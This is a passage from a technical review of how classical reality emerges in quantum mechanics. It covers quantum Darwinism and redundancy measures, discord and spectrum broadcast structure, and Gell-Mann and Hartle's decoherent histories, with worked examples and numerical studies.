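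where h(x) = −x log₂x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty of an event with probability x.

The system's entropy is almost exactly one bit because 100 qubits have decohered it. The joint entropy of the system and fragment equals the entropy of the qubits outside the fragment, which is also almost exactly one bit as long as there are many of them. These two entropies cancel in the formula for mutual information, leaving I(S:F) ≈ H(F).

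One qubit gives 0.47 bits, four give 0.875 and five give 0.92. With δ = 0.1 the threshold is 0.9 bits, so a fragment needs five qubits and the redundancy is 100/5 = 20. Ten qubits give 0.99 bits, and fifty give one bit. The curve stays nearly flat up to 95 qubits, where it reaches 1.08 bits, then rises to 1.53 at 99 and 2 when the observer has all 100.

Redundancy depends only weakly on the deficit δ. Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the required fragment size from five qubits to ten and halves the redundancy. Blume-Kohout and Zurek found the same weak dependence in states with this branching form, even when they chose the record states at random. Redundancy grew in proportion to the number of subsystems, while changing δ from 2% to 25% changed it by less than a factor of two. To avoid counting purely quantum correlations, they report the lower bound (1 − δ)N_δ − 1, where N_δ is the number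 of adequate fragments. In the example, this gives 17 instead of 20 at δ = 0.1.

Poor records don't prevent redundancy if there are enough of them. Touil and colleagues show that a larger fragment compensates exactly for a weaker interaction, because only the product of the overlaps matters. If the overlap were 0.98 instead of 0.8, an observer would need about eleven times as many qubits to learn the same amount, but a large enough environment would still contain many copies.

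### Why only one observable has many records

The example assumed that the environment qubits respond to 0 and 1. Ollivier and colleagues wanted to show that redundancy selects an observable without this assumption. A complete record is not enough to select one, because the environment as a whole carries information about nearly every observable of the system. As with the entangled pair of qubits, someone who holds all 100 environment qubits can choose to predict either "0 or 1" or "+ or −".

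Requiring many records restricts which observables the environment can record. Suppose that a measurement on one fragment reveals the value of an observable A with certainty, and that a measurement on a separate fragment does the same for B. Ollivier and colleagues prove that the first measurement, with outcomes that indicate the same value of A grouped together, changes the joint state of system and environment exactly as a direct measurement of A would. The same holds for B. Because the order of measurements on separate fragments makes no difference, the order of direct measurements of A and B can't either. A and B must therefore commute, at least on the states that the system might actually be in, so the environment can't hold many perfect records of both "0 or 1" and "+ or −".

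Observables that commute have a joint refinement, which specifies the values of both at once. If the environment holds many records of A and many of B, it also holds many of the pair. Ollivier and colleagues repeat this step for every redundantly recorded observable and arrive at a single finest one, which they call π. Anything that a small fragment reveals about another observable σ comes through the correlation between σ and π:

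Î_m(σ) = I(σ:π).

The left side is the most that a measurement on m subsystems can reveal about σ, and the equation holds once m is large enough to reveal π but still far below N. In the example, π distinguishes 0 from 1. Knowing that the system is 0 does not help predict whether a test would find + or −, so a small fragment reveals nothing about the result of that test.

The theorem allows π to be trivial. If the environment has barely interacted with the system, π always has the same value. The algebra also doesn't identify π with the pointer observable, so Ollivier and colleagues rely on the dynamics for that. Pointer states survive the interaction, so the environment can register them repeatedly, whereas other states change before a second record forms. Ollivier and colleagues outline the proof for perfect records and extend it to nearly perfect ones under assumptions that the usual models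 of decoherence satisfy.

A simulation with 50 environment spins shows how narrow the selection is. A spin is a two-state quantum system whose observables correspond to directions in space. With δ = 0.1, the theory predicts redundant records only for directions within 0.23 radians (about 13 degrees) of the pointer direction, and the simulation agreed closely. A stronger or longer interaction changed the number of copies but not the recorded directions. Even random measurements on one environment spin at a time eventually gave observers all the available information about the pointer states, though not about their superpositions.

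Redundancy depends on how one divides the environment into subsystems. Blume-Kohout and Zurek point out that if any division were allowed, one could redraw the boundaries so that every state with some entanglement between system and environment contained perfect copies, and redundancy would mean no more than decoherence. Ollivier and colleagues prove their theorem for any fixed division, but concede that a different division could make a different observable redundant. They suggest using locality to choose the division, because observers occupy different regions of space and the known forces act locally.

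Redundancy also leaves the choice of macrostates partly open. The theorem selects the finest recorded observable, but anything computable from its values has many records too. Suppose light scattered from the four-particle box records how many red and how many blue particles are on the left. The same light also records the total number on the left, so the colour partition and the counting partition are both redundantly recorded. Redundancy rules out quantities incompatible with π, but a describer may still choose how coarsely to describe π.

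### Where mutual information overstates agreement

In 2004 Ollivier and colleagues defined information in terms of measurement outcomes. Later work mostly used I(S:F), which is easier to calculate but also includes quantum correlations that an observer who has only the fragment can't use.

Suppose the system and the fragment are qubits in the entangled state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, and noise replaces the pair with a completely random one a quarter of the time. If two people each measure one qubit for 0 or 1, they disagree one time in eight, so the fragment supplies only 0.46 bits about the system's value. No other choice of measurement does better. Yet the mutual information is about 1.01 bits, which makes the fragment appear to carry a full record, since H(S) is one bit.

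The Holevo quantity separates the two kinds of correlation. Let pₐ be the probability of pointer state a, and ρₐ the state of the fragment when the system is in a. Then

χ = H(Σ pₐρₐ) − Σ pₐH(ρₐ).

The first term is the fragment's entropy for someone who doesn't know the pointer state, and the second is its average entropy for someone who does. No measurement on the fragment can reveal more than χ about the pointer state. The rest of the mutual information is the quantum discord, D = I − χ. In the noisy pair, D is about 0.55 bits, more than half of I.

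The same problem occurs in published models. In *Strong Quantum Darwinism and Strong Independence is equivalent to Spectrum Broadcast Structure*, Le and Olaya-Castro (2018) cite a calculation by Pleasance and Garraway for a qubit in a bosonic environment, one whose excitations behave like photons. The plot of mutual information had a plateau, but it consisted largely of discord. Le and Olaya-Castro had also found appreciable discord in a different model that seemed to satisfy quantum Darwinism. They conclude that such states are not objective, because discord prevents observers from learning the system's state without disturbing it.

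In the 100-qubit example, discord is negligible until the observer holds nearly everything. A smaller discrepancy remains because χ is only an upper limit on what a measurement can reveal. Touil and colleagues calculate how much the best possible measurement can reveal, and the last column below applies their formula to the example.

| Qubits in the fragment | Mutual information (bits) | Holevo quantity (bits) | Best measurement (bits) |
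|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 99 | 1.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The record states overlap, so nobody can tell them apart perfectly. An observer with one qubit can guess the system's value correctly at most 80% of the time, and an observer with five qubits at most 97% of the time. If we count only the information an observer can extract, a fragment needs seven qubits to pass the 0.9-bit threshold, and the redundancy is about 14, not 20. Touil and colleagues estimate that the two ways of counting differ by at most about 37% when δ is 0.2 or less, and they consider the difference unimportant for the emergence of a classical world. That is reasonable for a state like this one, where the discord in small fragments is close to zero, but it wouldn't be for the cases that Le and Olaya-Castro describe.

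### Spectrum broadcast structure and strong quantum Darwinism

Ryszard Horodecki, Jarosław Korbicz and Paweł Horodecki avoid thresholds by specifying the form of the quantum state directly. In *Quantum origins of objectivity* they ask what the joint state of a system and its observed fragments must look like if observers are to learn the system's state without disturbing it. Their answer, spectrum broadcast structure, is a state of the form

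ρ = Σ pᵢ |i⟩⟨i| ⊗ ρᵢ⁽¹⁾ ⊗ ρᵢ⁽²⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ ρᵢ⁽ᶠ⁾.

Here |i⟩ is a pointer state with probability pᵢ, and ρᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the state of the k-th of f fragments when the system is in |i⟩. There are no interference terms between different pointer states. Within each fragment, the states for different values of i are perfectly distinguishable, so every observer can read off i. Once i is known, the fragments are independent.

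The 100-qubit state as a whole doesn't have spectrum broadcast structure, because it is a superposition. But suppose that 20 of the qubits escape and four observers receive 20 each. Losing the escaped qubits multiplies the interference by 0.8^20, or about 0.01. The two record states in each observer's group overlap by the same amount, and the groups are exactly independent for a given value of the system. The remaining state is then very close to spectrum broadcast structure. If the observers received only five qubits each, the overlap would be 0.33 and the approximation would be poor.

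Every state with spectrum broadcast structure satisfies quantum Darwinism's original condition on mutual information, but the converse fails because of discord. Le and Olaya-Castro proposed strong quantum Darwinism to close the gap. It requires

I(S:F) = I_acc(S:F) = χ = H(S),

where I_acc, the accessible information, is what the best measurement on the fragment reveals. The condition must hold for each observer's fragment and for all of the observed fragments together. Equality of I and χ means that there is no discord, while equality with H(S) means that the record is complete. To describe states that fall short, Le and Olaya-Castro suggest the measure (H(S) − χ + D)/2H(S), which is 0 for a perfectly objective state. It comes to about 0.04 for a five-qubit fragment in the example and 0.55 for the noisy entangled pair.

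Le and Olaya-Castro's theorem states that strong quantum Darwinism together with strong independence is equivalent to spectrum broadcast structure. Strong independence means that the fragments share no information beyond what they reveal about the system. The theorem stated this condition only for pairs of fragments, which turned out to be too weak. *Comment on "Strong Quantum Darwinism and Strong Independence are Equivalent to Spectrum Broadcast Structure"* (Feller, Roussel and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample with a qubit and three fragments, each of which can read 0, 1 or 2. If the system is 0, all three fragments read 0. If it is 1, they read 111, 122, 212 or 221 with equal probability.

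Each fragment reveals the system's value, since a reading of 0 means 0 and any other reading means 1. Two fragments alone are independent when the system is 1, because all four combinations of 1 and 2 are equally likely. The three together are not, because the number of 1s is always odd, so that any two readings determine the third. Feller and colleagues therefore require the total mutual information among all the fragments to vanish once the system's state is given:

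I(E₁, …, E_f | S) = 0,

where E₁ to E_f are the fragments. With this correction the proof is short. The absence of discord removes the interference terms, independence turns the fragments' joint state into a product for each pointer state, and complete accessible information makes the records perfectly distinguishable.

Le and Olaya-Castro (2021) accepted the new formula in their *Reply to Comment*. They added that their proofs still held because they had used the verbal definition of strong independence, which was correct.

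The counterexample is also relevant to whether objectivity needs independence at all. Three observers with one fragment each would all learn the system's value and agree about it, even though their readings are also correlated in a way unrelated to the system. Le and Olaya-Castro therefore hold that spectrum broadcast structure is too strong a requirement, and that strong quantum Darwinism alone is necessary and sufficient for objectivity as they define it. That seems right for agreement about the system's state, but independence matters if the aim is also to show that the system's state accounts for everything the fragments have in common.

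### Newer measures of shared information

Strong quantum Darwinism and spectrum broadcast structure are exact conditions, which real states meet only approximately, so there is still a need for a number. Tank (2026), in *Functional Information in Quantum Darwinism*, counts a fragment as adequate if its Holevo quantity is at least (1 − δ)H(S). The size at which half of all randomly chosen fragments become adequate then replaces m_δ, and the measure of objectivity is the logarithm of the redundancy:

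F_QD = log₂R_δ.

The 100-qubit example scores log₂20, or about 4.3 bits. This definition has the advantage of excluding discord from the start. It also makes a limit on redundancy explicit. A fragment can't store more information than its size allows, so an environment of N qubits can hold at most about N/[(1 − δ)H(S)] adequate records. Tank also derives the minimum heat released in making the records, assuming that every adequate fragment becomes a stable classical record. Each additional bit of F_QD doubles the number of records and therefore the minimum heat.

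Tank presents the measure as free of arbitrary thresholds, but δ and the choice of half the fragments are both thresholds. The claim that F_QD can't overestimate the number of usable records is also too strong. Five qubits in the example pass the Holevo test with 0.92 bits, although no measurement on them yields more than 0.82. The simulations are harder to assess, because the preprint gives the size of the environment as 64 spins in one place and about 130,000 in another.

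Measuring how much information each fragment carries may not show whether the fragments carry the same information. Suppose that one fragment records how many red particles are on the left of the four-particle box and another records how many blue ones are. If all 16 arrangements are equally likely, each fragment carries 1.5 bits, but they share no information. R_δ avoids this problem by counting only fragments that carry nearly all the information about the system. When fragments carry less, another method is needed to identify what they share.

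*Quantum Partial Information Decompositions, an Operational Order on Ensembles, and Direct Quantifications* (Nico-Katz, 2026) divides the Holevo quantity into redundant information, which several fragments carry; unique information, which only one carries; and synergistic information, which observers can obtain only by combining fragments, as with parity. A simple version measures redundancy as the smallest Holevo quantity among the fragments. Nico-Katz notes that this systematically overestimates redundancy. In the red and blue case, it would give 1.5 bits. A stricter version counts only the information an observer could obtain from every fragment by processing that fragment alone. This is closer to a shared record in the quantum Darwinist sense, but calculating it requires solving nested optimisation problems that are hard even for small systems.

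## The view that conserved quantities define the classical description

Einselection and quantum Darwinism both begin by dividing the world into a system and its environment. Gell-Mann and Hartle wanted a quantum mechanics of the whole universe, which has no environment and no outside observer. They therefore worked with histories, which are sequences of alternatives at a series of times, and asked which sets of histories can have probabilities. Many sets can, and those that match everyday experience follow energy, momentum and other nearly conserved quantities, averaged over small volumes.

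### Histories and when their probabilities add

A projection is an operator that represents a yes-or-no question, such as whether the Earth's centre of mass is in a certain region. It keeps the part of the quantum state for which the answer is yes and removes the rest. Let H be the Hamiltonian, the operator that generates change over time. In units where ħ = 1,

P(t) = e^(iHt) P e^(−iHt)

represents the same question asked at time t, while the state |Ψ⟩ itself stays fixed.

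A history α is one sequence of answers at times t₁ to tₙ. Its class operator is the product of the projections, with the earliest on the right:

C_α = Pₙ(tₙ) … P₂(t₂) P₁(t₁).

Applying C_α to the state gives the branch vector |Ψ_α⟩ = C_α|Ψ⟩, whose squared length is the candidate for the history's probability, p(α). Later questions may depend on earlier answers. For example, Gell-Mann and Hartle describe a history of the Earth that starts with a coarse description of interstellar gas and becomes finer only where a star, and then a planet, has condensed.

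The decoherence functional collects the overlaps between branch vectors:

D(α, α′) = ⟨Ψ_α′|Ψ_α⟩.

Its diagonal entries are the candidate probabilities, and its off-diagonal entries measure interference. If we merge two histories into a coarser one, their branch vectors add, and the squared length of the sum is

p(α) + p(α′) + 2 Re D(α, α′),

where Re means the real part. The probabilities therefore add correctly if D(α, α′) is close to zero whenever α and α′ differ. Gell-Mann and Hartle call this condition medium decoherence, and they call a set of coarse-grained histories that satisfies it a realm.

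A qubit can violate the condition. Suppose it starts as |0⟩, and a rotation turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. The rotation acts twice, and the histories specify whether the qubit is 0 or 1 after each rotation. All four histories have p(α) = ¼, so the two that end in 0 add up to ½. But two rotations return the qubit to |0⟩, so it ends in 0 with probability 1. Interference between the two histories contributes the other ½.

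A second qubit can interact with the first between the rotations and end in one of two states, depending on whether the first is 0 or 1. If these two states have overlap c, the interference entry becomes c/4 and the probability of the first qubit ending in 0 becomes (1 + c)/2. When the second qubit holds a perfect record of the first, c is 0 and the probability is ½, which equals the sum of the probabilities of the two histories. The histories of the first qubit then form a realm, because they leave out the qubit that holds the record.

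### Why quantum theory forces some coarse-graining

The most detailed histories possible would leave nothing out. At every available time they would ask a question so fine that each answer picks out a single quantum state |i⟩. The branch vector of such a history is

|iₙ⟩ ⟨iₙ|iₙ₋₁⟩ … ⟨i₂|i₁⟩ ⟨i₁|Ψ⟩.

Everything after |iₙ⟩ is a number, so two histories that end in the same state have parallel branch vectors. Their overlap is zero only if one of the numbers is zero. In general neither is, so the histories interfere as strongly as the lengths of their branch vectors allow and have no consistent probabilities.

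Gell-Mann and Hartle examine the exceptions, in which some of the numbers are zero, and find that a completely fine-grained set decoheres only if each final state has a single possible past. This happens if one asks at every time whether the system is still in the state |Ψ⟩, or asks questions whose answers never change. They call all such sets trivial.

The two qubits are a less obvious exception. If the histories describe both qubits and the record is perfect, there are four possible histories, each with its own final state, so they decohere. But these four branches fill the four-dimensional state space, so after a third rotation each final state would have two possible pasts, and decoherence would fail. A space of dimension d can hold at most d orthogonal branches, so a completely fine-grained set can't keep branching for long.

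Some coarse-graining is therefore unavoidable, regardless of anyone's abilities, but the argument does not determine which details to leave out. Any further coarse-graining of a realm is also a realm, and some pairs of realms are incompatible, meaning that no finer realm contains both.

### Why nearly conserved quantities are predictable

Textbooks often derive classical motion from Ehrenfest's theorem, which implies that the centre of a narrow wave packet follows Newton's law. Hartle (2008), in *The quasiclassical realms of this quantum universe*, objects that this derivation assumes that position is the variable that behaves classically. The derivation also describes only average values, whereas the claim that the Moon follows an orbit is about the probabilities of histories.

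Gell-Mann and Hartle try to derive the variables from conservation laws. They consider a large box of quantum fields with short-range forces and divide it into cells of volume V, each much wider than the range of the forces. If ε(x, t) is the energy density at a point, the corresponding quasiclassical variable for a cell is its average,

ε_V(t) = (1/V) ∫ ε(x, t) d³x,

with the integral taken over the cell. They average the densities of momentum and particle number in the same way. For the universe they also include quantities that are only approximately conserved, such as the number of baryons (protons, neutrons and related particles).

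Energy can leave a cell only through its walls. If we double the width of the cell, its contents grow eightfold but its surface only fourfold, so averages over large cells change slowly. When one cell fills the whole box, the variables are the total energy, momentum and particle number, which never change, so their histories decohere exactly, though trivially. Gell-Mann and Hartle take this as a sign that histories of averages over smaller cells should decohere approximately.

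Their approach doesn't need a permanent environment. At each time, the ignored variables are the internal arrangements of the cells, which absorb the information that would otherwise produce interference. These arrangements play the same role as the photons that scatter off a dust grain and decohere it.

The coupling to ignored variables also creates noise. Hartle illustrates the conflict with an oscillator of mass M in a bath of other oscillators at temperature T. The strength of the coupling is γ, and the histories follow the oscillator's position to a precision Δ. They decohere after a time of about

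t = ħ²/(2MγkTΔ²),

and the probability of a path x(t) is roughly proportional to

exp[−(M/8γkT) ∫ E² dt].

E is the amount by which the path violates the classical equation of motion, including friction. A stronger coupling or a hotter bath speeds up decoherence but also makes larger deviations from the classical path likely. A larger mass speeds up decoherence and makes such deviations less likely. Gell-Mann and Hartle argue that quasiclassical variables resist noise in a similar way, because their approximate conservation usually gives them a large inertia.

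In the four-particle box, conservation laws would narrow the choice of partition. If red particles never turn into blue ones, the number of each is conserved, and the finest quasiclassical description counts the two colours separately. If collisions can change a particle's colour, only the total number is conserved. Whether the arrangement is exactly LLRR does not correspond to any conserved quantity. According to Hartle, the conservation laws follow from the local symmetries of spacetime, so on this view the choice of partition does not depend on the describer's interests.

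### From local equilibrium to the equations of fluids

Forces inside a cell can rapidly rearrange its contents, while energy and particles need time to travel between cells. Each cell therefore settles into its own equilibrium long before the whole box does. Gell-Mann and Hartle describe this local equilibrium by the density matrix

ρ̃ = Z⁻¹ exp[−Σ β(ε_V − u·π_V − μν_V)],

where the sum runs over the cells and Z makes the probabilities add to 1. The averages π_V and ν_V are those of momentum and particle number. Every cell has its own inverse temperature β, velocity u and chemical potential μ, which controls how many particles it tends to hold.

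The exact conservation laws give five equations, one for energy, three for the components of momentum and one for particle number, each relating the rate of change of a density to a flow. On their own they aren't enough to predict anything, because the flow of momentum, for instance, depends on the stresses in the material. In local equilibrium, however, the stresses and flows depend only on β, u and μ, which are five numbers per cell determined by the five average densities. Substituting these stresses and flows into the conservation laws gives equations that contain only the densities, so the present densities determine the future ones.

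The familiar laws appear when the densities vary gradually from place to place. The stress then consists of the pressure, the momentum carried by the flow, and viscous terms proportional to differences in velocity. For a fluid of slow-moving particles, this gives the Navier–Stokes equation, the standard equation of motion for viscous fluids.

This derivation concerns averages, so Hartle's objection to the Ehrenfest theorem also applies to it. The physicist Jonathan Halliwell extended the derivation to histories in several papers from 1998 onwards. He considered N slow particles that interact in pairs through forces of range L. Each cell contains many particles and has a volume much larger than L³. The initial state has nearly definite values of all the quasiclassical variables, which is possible even though the variables do not commute.

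As Gell-Mann and Hartle summarise it, Halliwell showed that the relative fluctuations in each cell start small and stay small because of approximate conservation. For example, a cube of air 0.1 mm wide contains about 2.5 × 10^13 molecules, so independent random fluctuations in their number would be about two parts in ten million. Histories defined by ranges wider than the fluctuations then decohere, and probability concentrates on those that approximately follow the classical equations.

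The histories in Halliwell's result decohere because essentially only one of them has any appreciable probability, which leaves little for it to interfere with. The result therefore does not cover a state that contains several very different macroscopic histories, such as the state after a quantum measurement. Gell-Mann and Hartle consider the result the best available but think that much remains to be done, in particular because Halliwell's coarse-graining is probably much coarser than decoherence and predictability require.

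### The entropy of a quasiclassical description

Gell-Mann and Hartle define entropy as the information that a coarse-grained description leaves out. Suppose the description gives only the average values of certain quantities A₁ to A_M. Many density matrices agree with those averages. Their entropy is the largest value of −tr(ρ̃ ln ρ̃) among all of these matrices, which is the value for the matrix that assumes nothing beyond the averages. The maximum occurs at

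ρ̃ = Z⁻¹ exp(−Σ λₘAₘ),

where the numbers λₘ have whatever values reproduce the required averages.

To recover thermodynamics, let the quantities be the total energy H, momentum P and particle number N of the box. The matrix is then

ρ̃ = Z⁻¹ exp[−β(H − U·P − μN)],

with U the velocity of the box as a whole. Taking the logarithm and averaging gives

S = ln Z + β(⟨H⟩ − U·⟨P⟩ − μ⟨N⟩).

The free energy F is defined by ln Z = −β(F − U·⟨P⟩ − μ⟨N⟩). When we substitute this, the terms in momentum and particle number cancel, leaving

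S = β(⟨H⟩ − F),

which is the standard thermodynamic formula. For example, a system with two energy levels, 0 and 1, and an average energy of 0.25 has probabilities ¾ and ¼. Then β is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and F is about −0.26, so S ≈ 1.10 × 0.51 ≈ 0.56, the same as the Shannon entropy of the two probabilities.

Using the averages in each cell instead gives the local equilibrium matrix and an entropy that is a sum over cells. Merging cells removes constraints, so it cannot lower the entropy. Equilibrium has the highest entropy because only the totals constrain it.

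Gell-Mann and Hartle define this entropy for a description at one moment rather than for a history, and they use average values rather than the ranges of values that define histories. They make both choices because these lead to the entropy used in chemistry and physics. The construction therefore shows that the quasiclassical variables yield thermodynamic entropy, but not that decoherence alone would have led to it. It also leaves open whether this entropy is observer-independent, which a later section considers.

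For the entropy to rise, the universe must have started with nearly the lowest entropy that the coarse-graining allows, and the time needed to reach equilibrium must be long compared with its present age. Gravity helps with both conditions. Matter gains entropy by clumping, so the entropy of the nearly uniform early universe could rise a lot, and clumping then gathered much of the matter into stars and galaxies that rarely interact strongly. Approximate conservation also slows the approach to equilibrium across large distances.

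Separate systems all approach equilibrium in the same direction of time, and low total entropy doesn't explain why. Gell-Mann and Hartle infer that the matter that later formed these systems was itself far from equilibrium, which is a stronger condition on the initial state than low total entropy.

### How much of this is free of choice

Gell-Mann and Hartle consider the most detailed quasiclassical realms to be features of the universe that people exploit but do not choose. People can, however, choose a coarser description within the same family, such as one that follows only Mars's centre of mass. *Decoherent Histories Quantum Mechanics and Copenhagen Quantum Mechanics* (Gell-Mann and Hartle, 2021), a revised version of their earlier conclusions, gives the example of radioactive impurities in mica. The decaying atoms leave tracks with definite directions, whether or not a person or a cockroach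 ever looks at them.

Gell-Mann and Hartle also concede that quantum mechanics by itself favours no realm over another. Similarly, in the two-qubit example, the histories of the first qubit's 0s and 1s decohere if the record is perfect, but the definition of a realm does not require anyone to ask about 0 and 1. They exclude some unhelpful realms by requiring histories to be narratives, in which the answers to related questions at successive times show how something changes. They do not yet have a general rule for which questions count as related.

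In earlier work they had allowed that realms based on other variables might also be highly predictable. In 2007 they made the nearly conserved variables part of the definition of "quasiclassical", but left open whether incompatible, maximally detailed realms could be just as predictable and useful. The uniqueness of the quasiclassical variables is thus partly a matter of definition. Their substantive claim, that these variables decohere and obey closed equations, doesn't rule out other variables that do the same.

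### The set-selection problem

Dowker and Kent, in *On the Consistent Histories Approach to Quantum Mechanics* (1996), concluded that a fundamental theory capable of unconditional predictions needs a selection principle in addition to quantum mechanics. *Quantum Histories and Their Implications* explains that this is because the formalism gives probabilities only after someone has chosen a set of histories, and it doesn't single out any set as physically interesting. The formalism therefore can't determine whether the world will still be quasiclassical tomorrow. Some realms that describe the world classically today include superpositions of macroscopically different states tomorrow.

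The number of candidate sets of histories is enormous. Strasberg, Reinhard and Schindler (2023), in *Everything Everywhere All At Once*, explain that when the state space is large and the histories distinguish only a few alternatives, the choice of projections has far more free parameters than conditions to meet. *Approximate Consistency and Prediction Algorithms in Quantum Mechanics* connects this with theorems that rule out local hidden variables. These theorems imply that no single probability distribution covers the histories of all the sets together, so one can't avoid choosing a set by using them all at once.

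Different sets of histories can support conflicting conclusions. Suppose a particle starts in the state (|1⟩ + |2⟩ + |3⟩)/√3, spread over three boxes, and a later test finds it in (|1⟩ + |2⟩ − |3⟩)/√3. One set distinguishes histories by whether the particle is in box 1 at an intermediate time. If it isn't, boxes 2 and 3 contribute ⅓ and −⅓ to the amplitude for the final result, which cancel. The set decoheres exactly, and given the final result, the particle was certainly in box 1. But the set that distinguishes histories by whether the particle is in box 2 also decoheres, and by the same reasoning the particle was certainly in box 2.

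Gell-Mann and Hartle forbid combining inferences from incompatible realms. A set that distinguished all three boxes would not decohere, so no description places the particle in both boxes with certainty. This rule avoids the contradiction but doesn't determine which of the two conclusions to believe. Wallden (2014), in *Contrary Inferences in Consistent Histories and a Set Selection Criterion*, proposes allowing only sets whose certain conclusions do not depend on the choice of set. His criterion excludes such conflicts but still leaves more than one set.

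In response to Dowker and Kent, Gell-Mann and Hartle say that their account of quasiclassical realms could be seen as steps towards a selection principle, but they prefer to base the fundamental theory on decoherence alone, without such a principle. *Choice of Consistent Family, and Quantum Incompatibility* agrees that the theory selects no set of histories, but disputes that this is a defect. It argues that Dowker and Kent wrongly treat the sets as mutually exclusive, as if only one could be the true one, and it likens choosing a set to choosing which questions to ask. This reply is coherent, but if it is right, the theory alone does not determine a classical description.

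Whereas Gell-Mann and Hartle select histories by conservation and predictability, Riedel, Zurek and Zwolak proposed in 2016 to select them by redundant records. They argued that the events of an objective past are those recorded in many separate parts of the world, so that many people can independently reconstruct them. Most decoherent sets fail this test. Exact decoherence guarantees only that some measurement could reveal the history, and that measurement might require access to the whole system at once. Redundancy is a much stricter requirement, and it rules out conflicting perfect records for the same reason as in quantum Darwinism. Like quantum Darwinism, it requires dividing the world into parts.

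### Numerical tests

Until recently, physicists had calculated the decoherence functional mostly for oscillators in a thermal bath or with approximations that assume an environment without memory. Strasberg and colleagues instead solved the Schrödinger equation exactly for an isolated system in a single, fully specified quantum state. The system consists of two identical bodies that exchange energy, and a macrostate specifies only whether the first has more energy than the second, the same amount or less. The equal-energy macrostate contains three times as many states as either of the others.

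The coupling between macrostates consists of random numbers, a standard way to imitate a complicated, chaotic system. Strasberg and colleagues varied the dimension d of the state space from 5 to 50,000 and followed histories with up to five time points. They measured the average interference between pairs of histories and the largest difference it made to outcome probabilities. Both fell roughly as d^(−a), with exponents that depended on the coupling and the initial state.

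| Coupling and initial state | Exponent a, average interference | Exponent a, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Weak coupling, random equilibrium state | about 0.5 | about 0.4 |
| Weak coupling, state of definite total energy | about 0.44 | about 0.2 |
| Strong coupling, random equilibrium state, five times | about 0.15 | about 0 |

Since d grows exponentially with the number of particles, even a small positive exponent suppresses interference almost completely in a large system. If d is 10^100, which corresponds to roughly a hundred particles, an exponent of 0.2 gives a suppression factor of 10^(−20).

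The strong-coupling case provides the best evidence for Gell-Mann and Hartle's view. The macrostates are as coarse as before, but the coupling is ten times stronger, so the energy of each body is no longer nearly conserved. Decoherence becomes much weaker and may disappear in the worst case. Coarseness is therefore not enough for strong decoherence in this model, and the variables also have to change slowly. But the model has only three macrostates and no spatial cells, so it doesn't test the fluid variables themselves.

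The simulations also show that decoherence can occur without a tendency for entropy to rise. When the system starts in equilibrium, histories in which heat flows so as to raise the entropy are as likely as histories in which the entropy falls, and both kinds decohere. This fits Gell-Mann and Hartle's claim that rising entropy needs a special initial state.

Strasberg and colleagues use the results to answer the set-selection objection. They argue that most decoherent sets are fragile. For instance, one can build a set by testing whether the system is in exactly the state |ψ(t)⟩ that it has evolved into. This set decoheres, but it stops doing so if the initial state or the timing changes slightly while the tests stay the same. By contrast, they found that slow and coarse variables approximately decohered for every initial state, Hamiltonian and timing that they tried. Slightly altered versions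 of the macrostates also gave similar results, which they welcome because no two people observe precisely the same quantity.

They admit that they have not proved that most decoherent sets are fragile. Their criterion also selects a large region of similar descriptions rather than a single partition. That would be enough for people to agree about the position of a stone, but someone could still choose among the descriptions in the region.

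Later work examined whether the rest of the system has to be chaotic. Wang and Strasberg (2024), in *Decoherence of Histories*, simulated a chain of spins and changed it from chaotic to integrable, meaning it has so many conserved quantities that its motion stays regular. *Decoherent Histories from Local Spectral Dephasing in Quantum Many-Body Systems* (2026) summarizes their findings. Before equilibrium, interference fell exponentially with system size in chaotic chains and more weakly in integrable chains whose excitations interact, but showed no such fall when the excitations didn't interact. So although a few conserved quantities help make a classical description possible, too many preserve the regularities that let histories interfere.

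Chaos isn't strictly necessary for histories to decohere, however. In *Emergence of non-Markovian Decoherent Histories in Integrable Environment* (2025), interference between a local variable's histories is suppressed even though the environment is integrable. The environment works like a tape recorder, with successive parts of it storing what the variable did earlier.

*Emergent classicality and wavefunction branching in an isolated quantum many-body system* (2026) comes closer to showing several classical histories at once. It studies many qubits that together behave like a chaotic spinning top, with weak disorder that lets the system's internal details act as a decohering environment. The wavefunction continually splits into branches that follow different classical trajectories, even after a single wave packet would have spread too far to obey the Ehrenfest theorem. Halliwell's result,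 which has a single dominant history, did not cover this kind of branching.

### Approximate decoherence and the limits of records

Exact decoherence would guarantee a record of every history somewhere in the final state, but real decoherence is only approximate. Strasberg, Schindler and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Approximate Decoherence, Recoherence and Records in Isolated Quantum Systems* that a final macrostate of dimension 10^10 has room for at most 10^10 exactly orthogonal histories, but for more than 10^43 histories whose pairwise overlaps are all below 10^(−4).

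Any two of these histories are easy to tell apart, but picking one out of many is harder because their small overlaps add up. If 10^8 histories have overlaps of about 10^(−4), each history's squared overlaps with the others are about 10^(−8) and sum to about 1. For overlaps that behave like random numbers, Strasberg and colleagues find that even the best possible measurement then identifies the correct history at most 85% of the time on average. That measurement would generally act on the whole system, so observers who can measure only local, coarse properties would probably do worse.

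The problem gets worse for very long histories, when there are more of them than the space can hold. In the simulations, some histories began to interfere again while the rest remained decoherent. Most of those that interfered had sequences of outcomes that are very atypical under Born's rule, so an observer with a typical past might not notice the interference.

Histories can also decohere without redundant records. *Decoherent histories with(out) objectivity in a (broken) apparatus* (2025) studies a model of a measuring apparatus with two phases, only one of which produces objective information in the quantum Darwinist sense. Histories of a coarse total over the apparatus decohere in both phases once the apparatus is large, although their probabilities differ between the phases. They don't decohere when the measurements are too fine. A predictable classical description can therefore exist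 without many copies of its information, so requiring redundancy as well as decoherence would exclude some histories that decoherence alone allows.

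## The view that spatial locality and records fix the branches

Quantum Darwinism requires dividing the world into a system and its environment, but objects form and break apart, so no single division suits all times. Riedel (2025), in *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!*, therefore starts from the complete wavefunction of a large collection of atoms, without specifying which atoms belong to a coffee cup or whether a cup exists. The task is to write a program that takes this wavefunction and returns its branches, the orthogonal components that behave as separate classical alternatives.

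The program also requires information about what is located where. Riedel assumes that the world consists of many small sites, such as qubits on a grid, each with its own state space. The program assumes nothing else in advance, such as a system, an apparatus or a preferred set of variables. A later section discusses whether nature is divided this way.

### Records without a system

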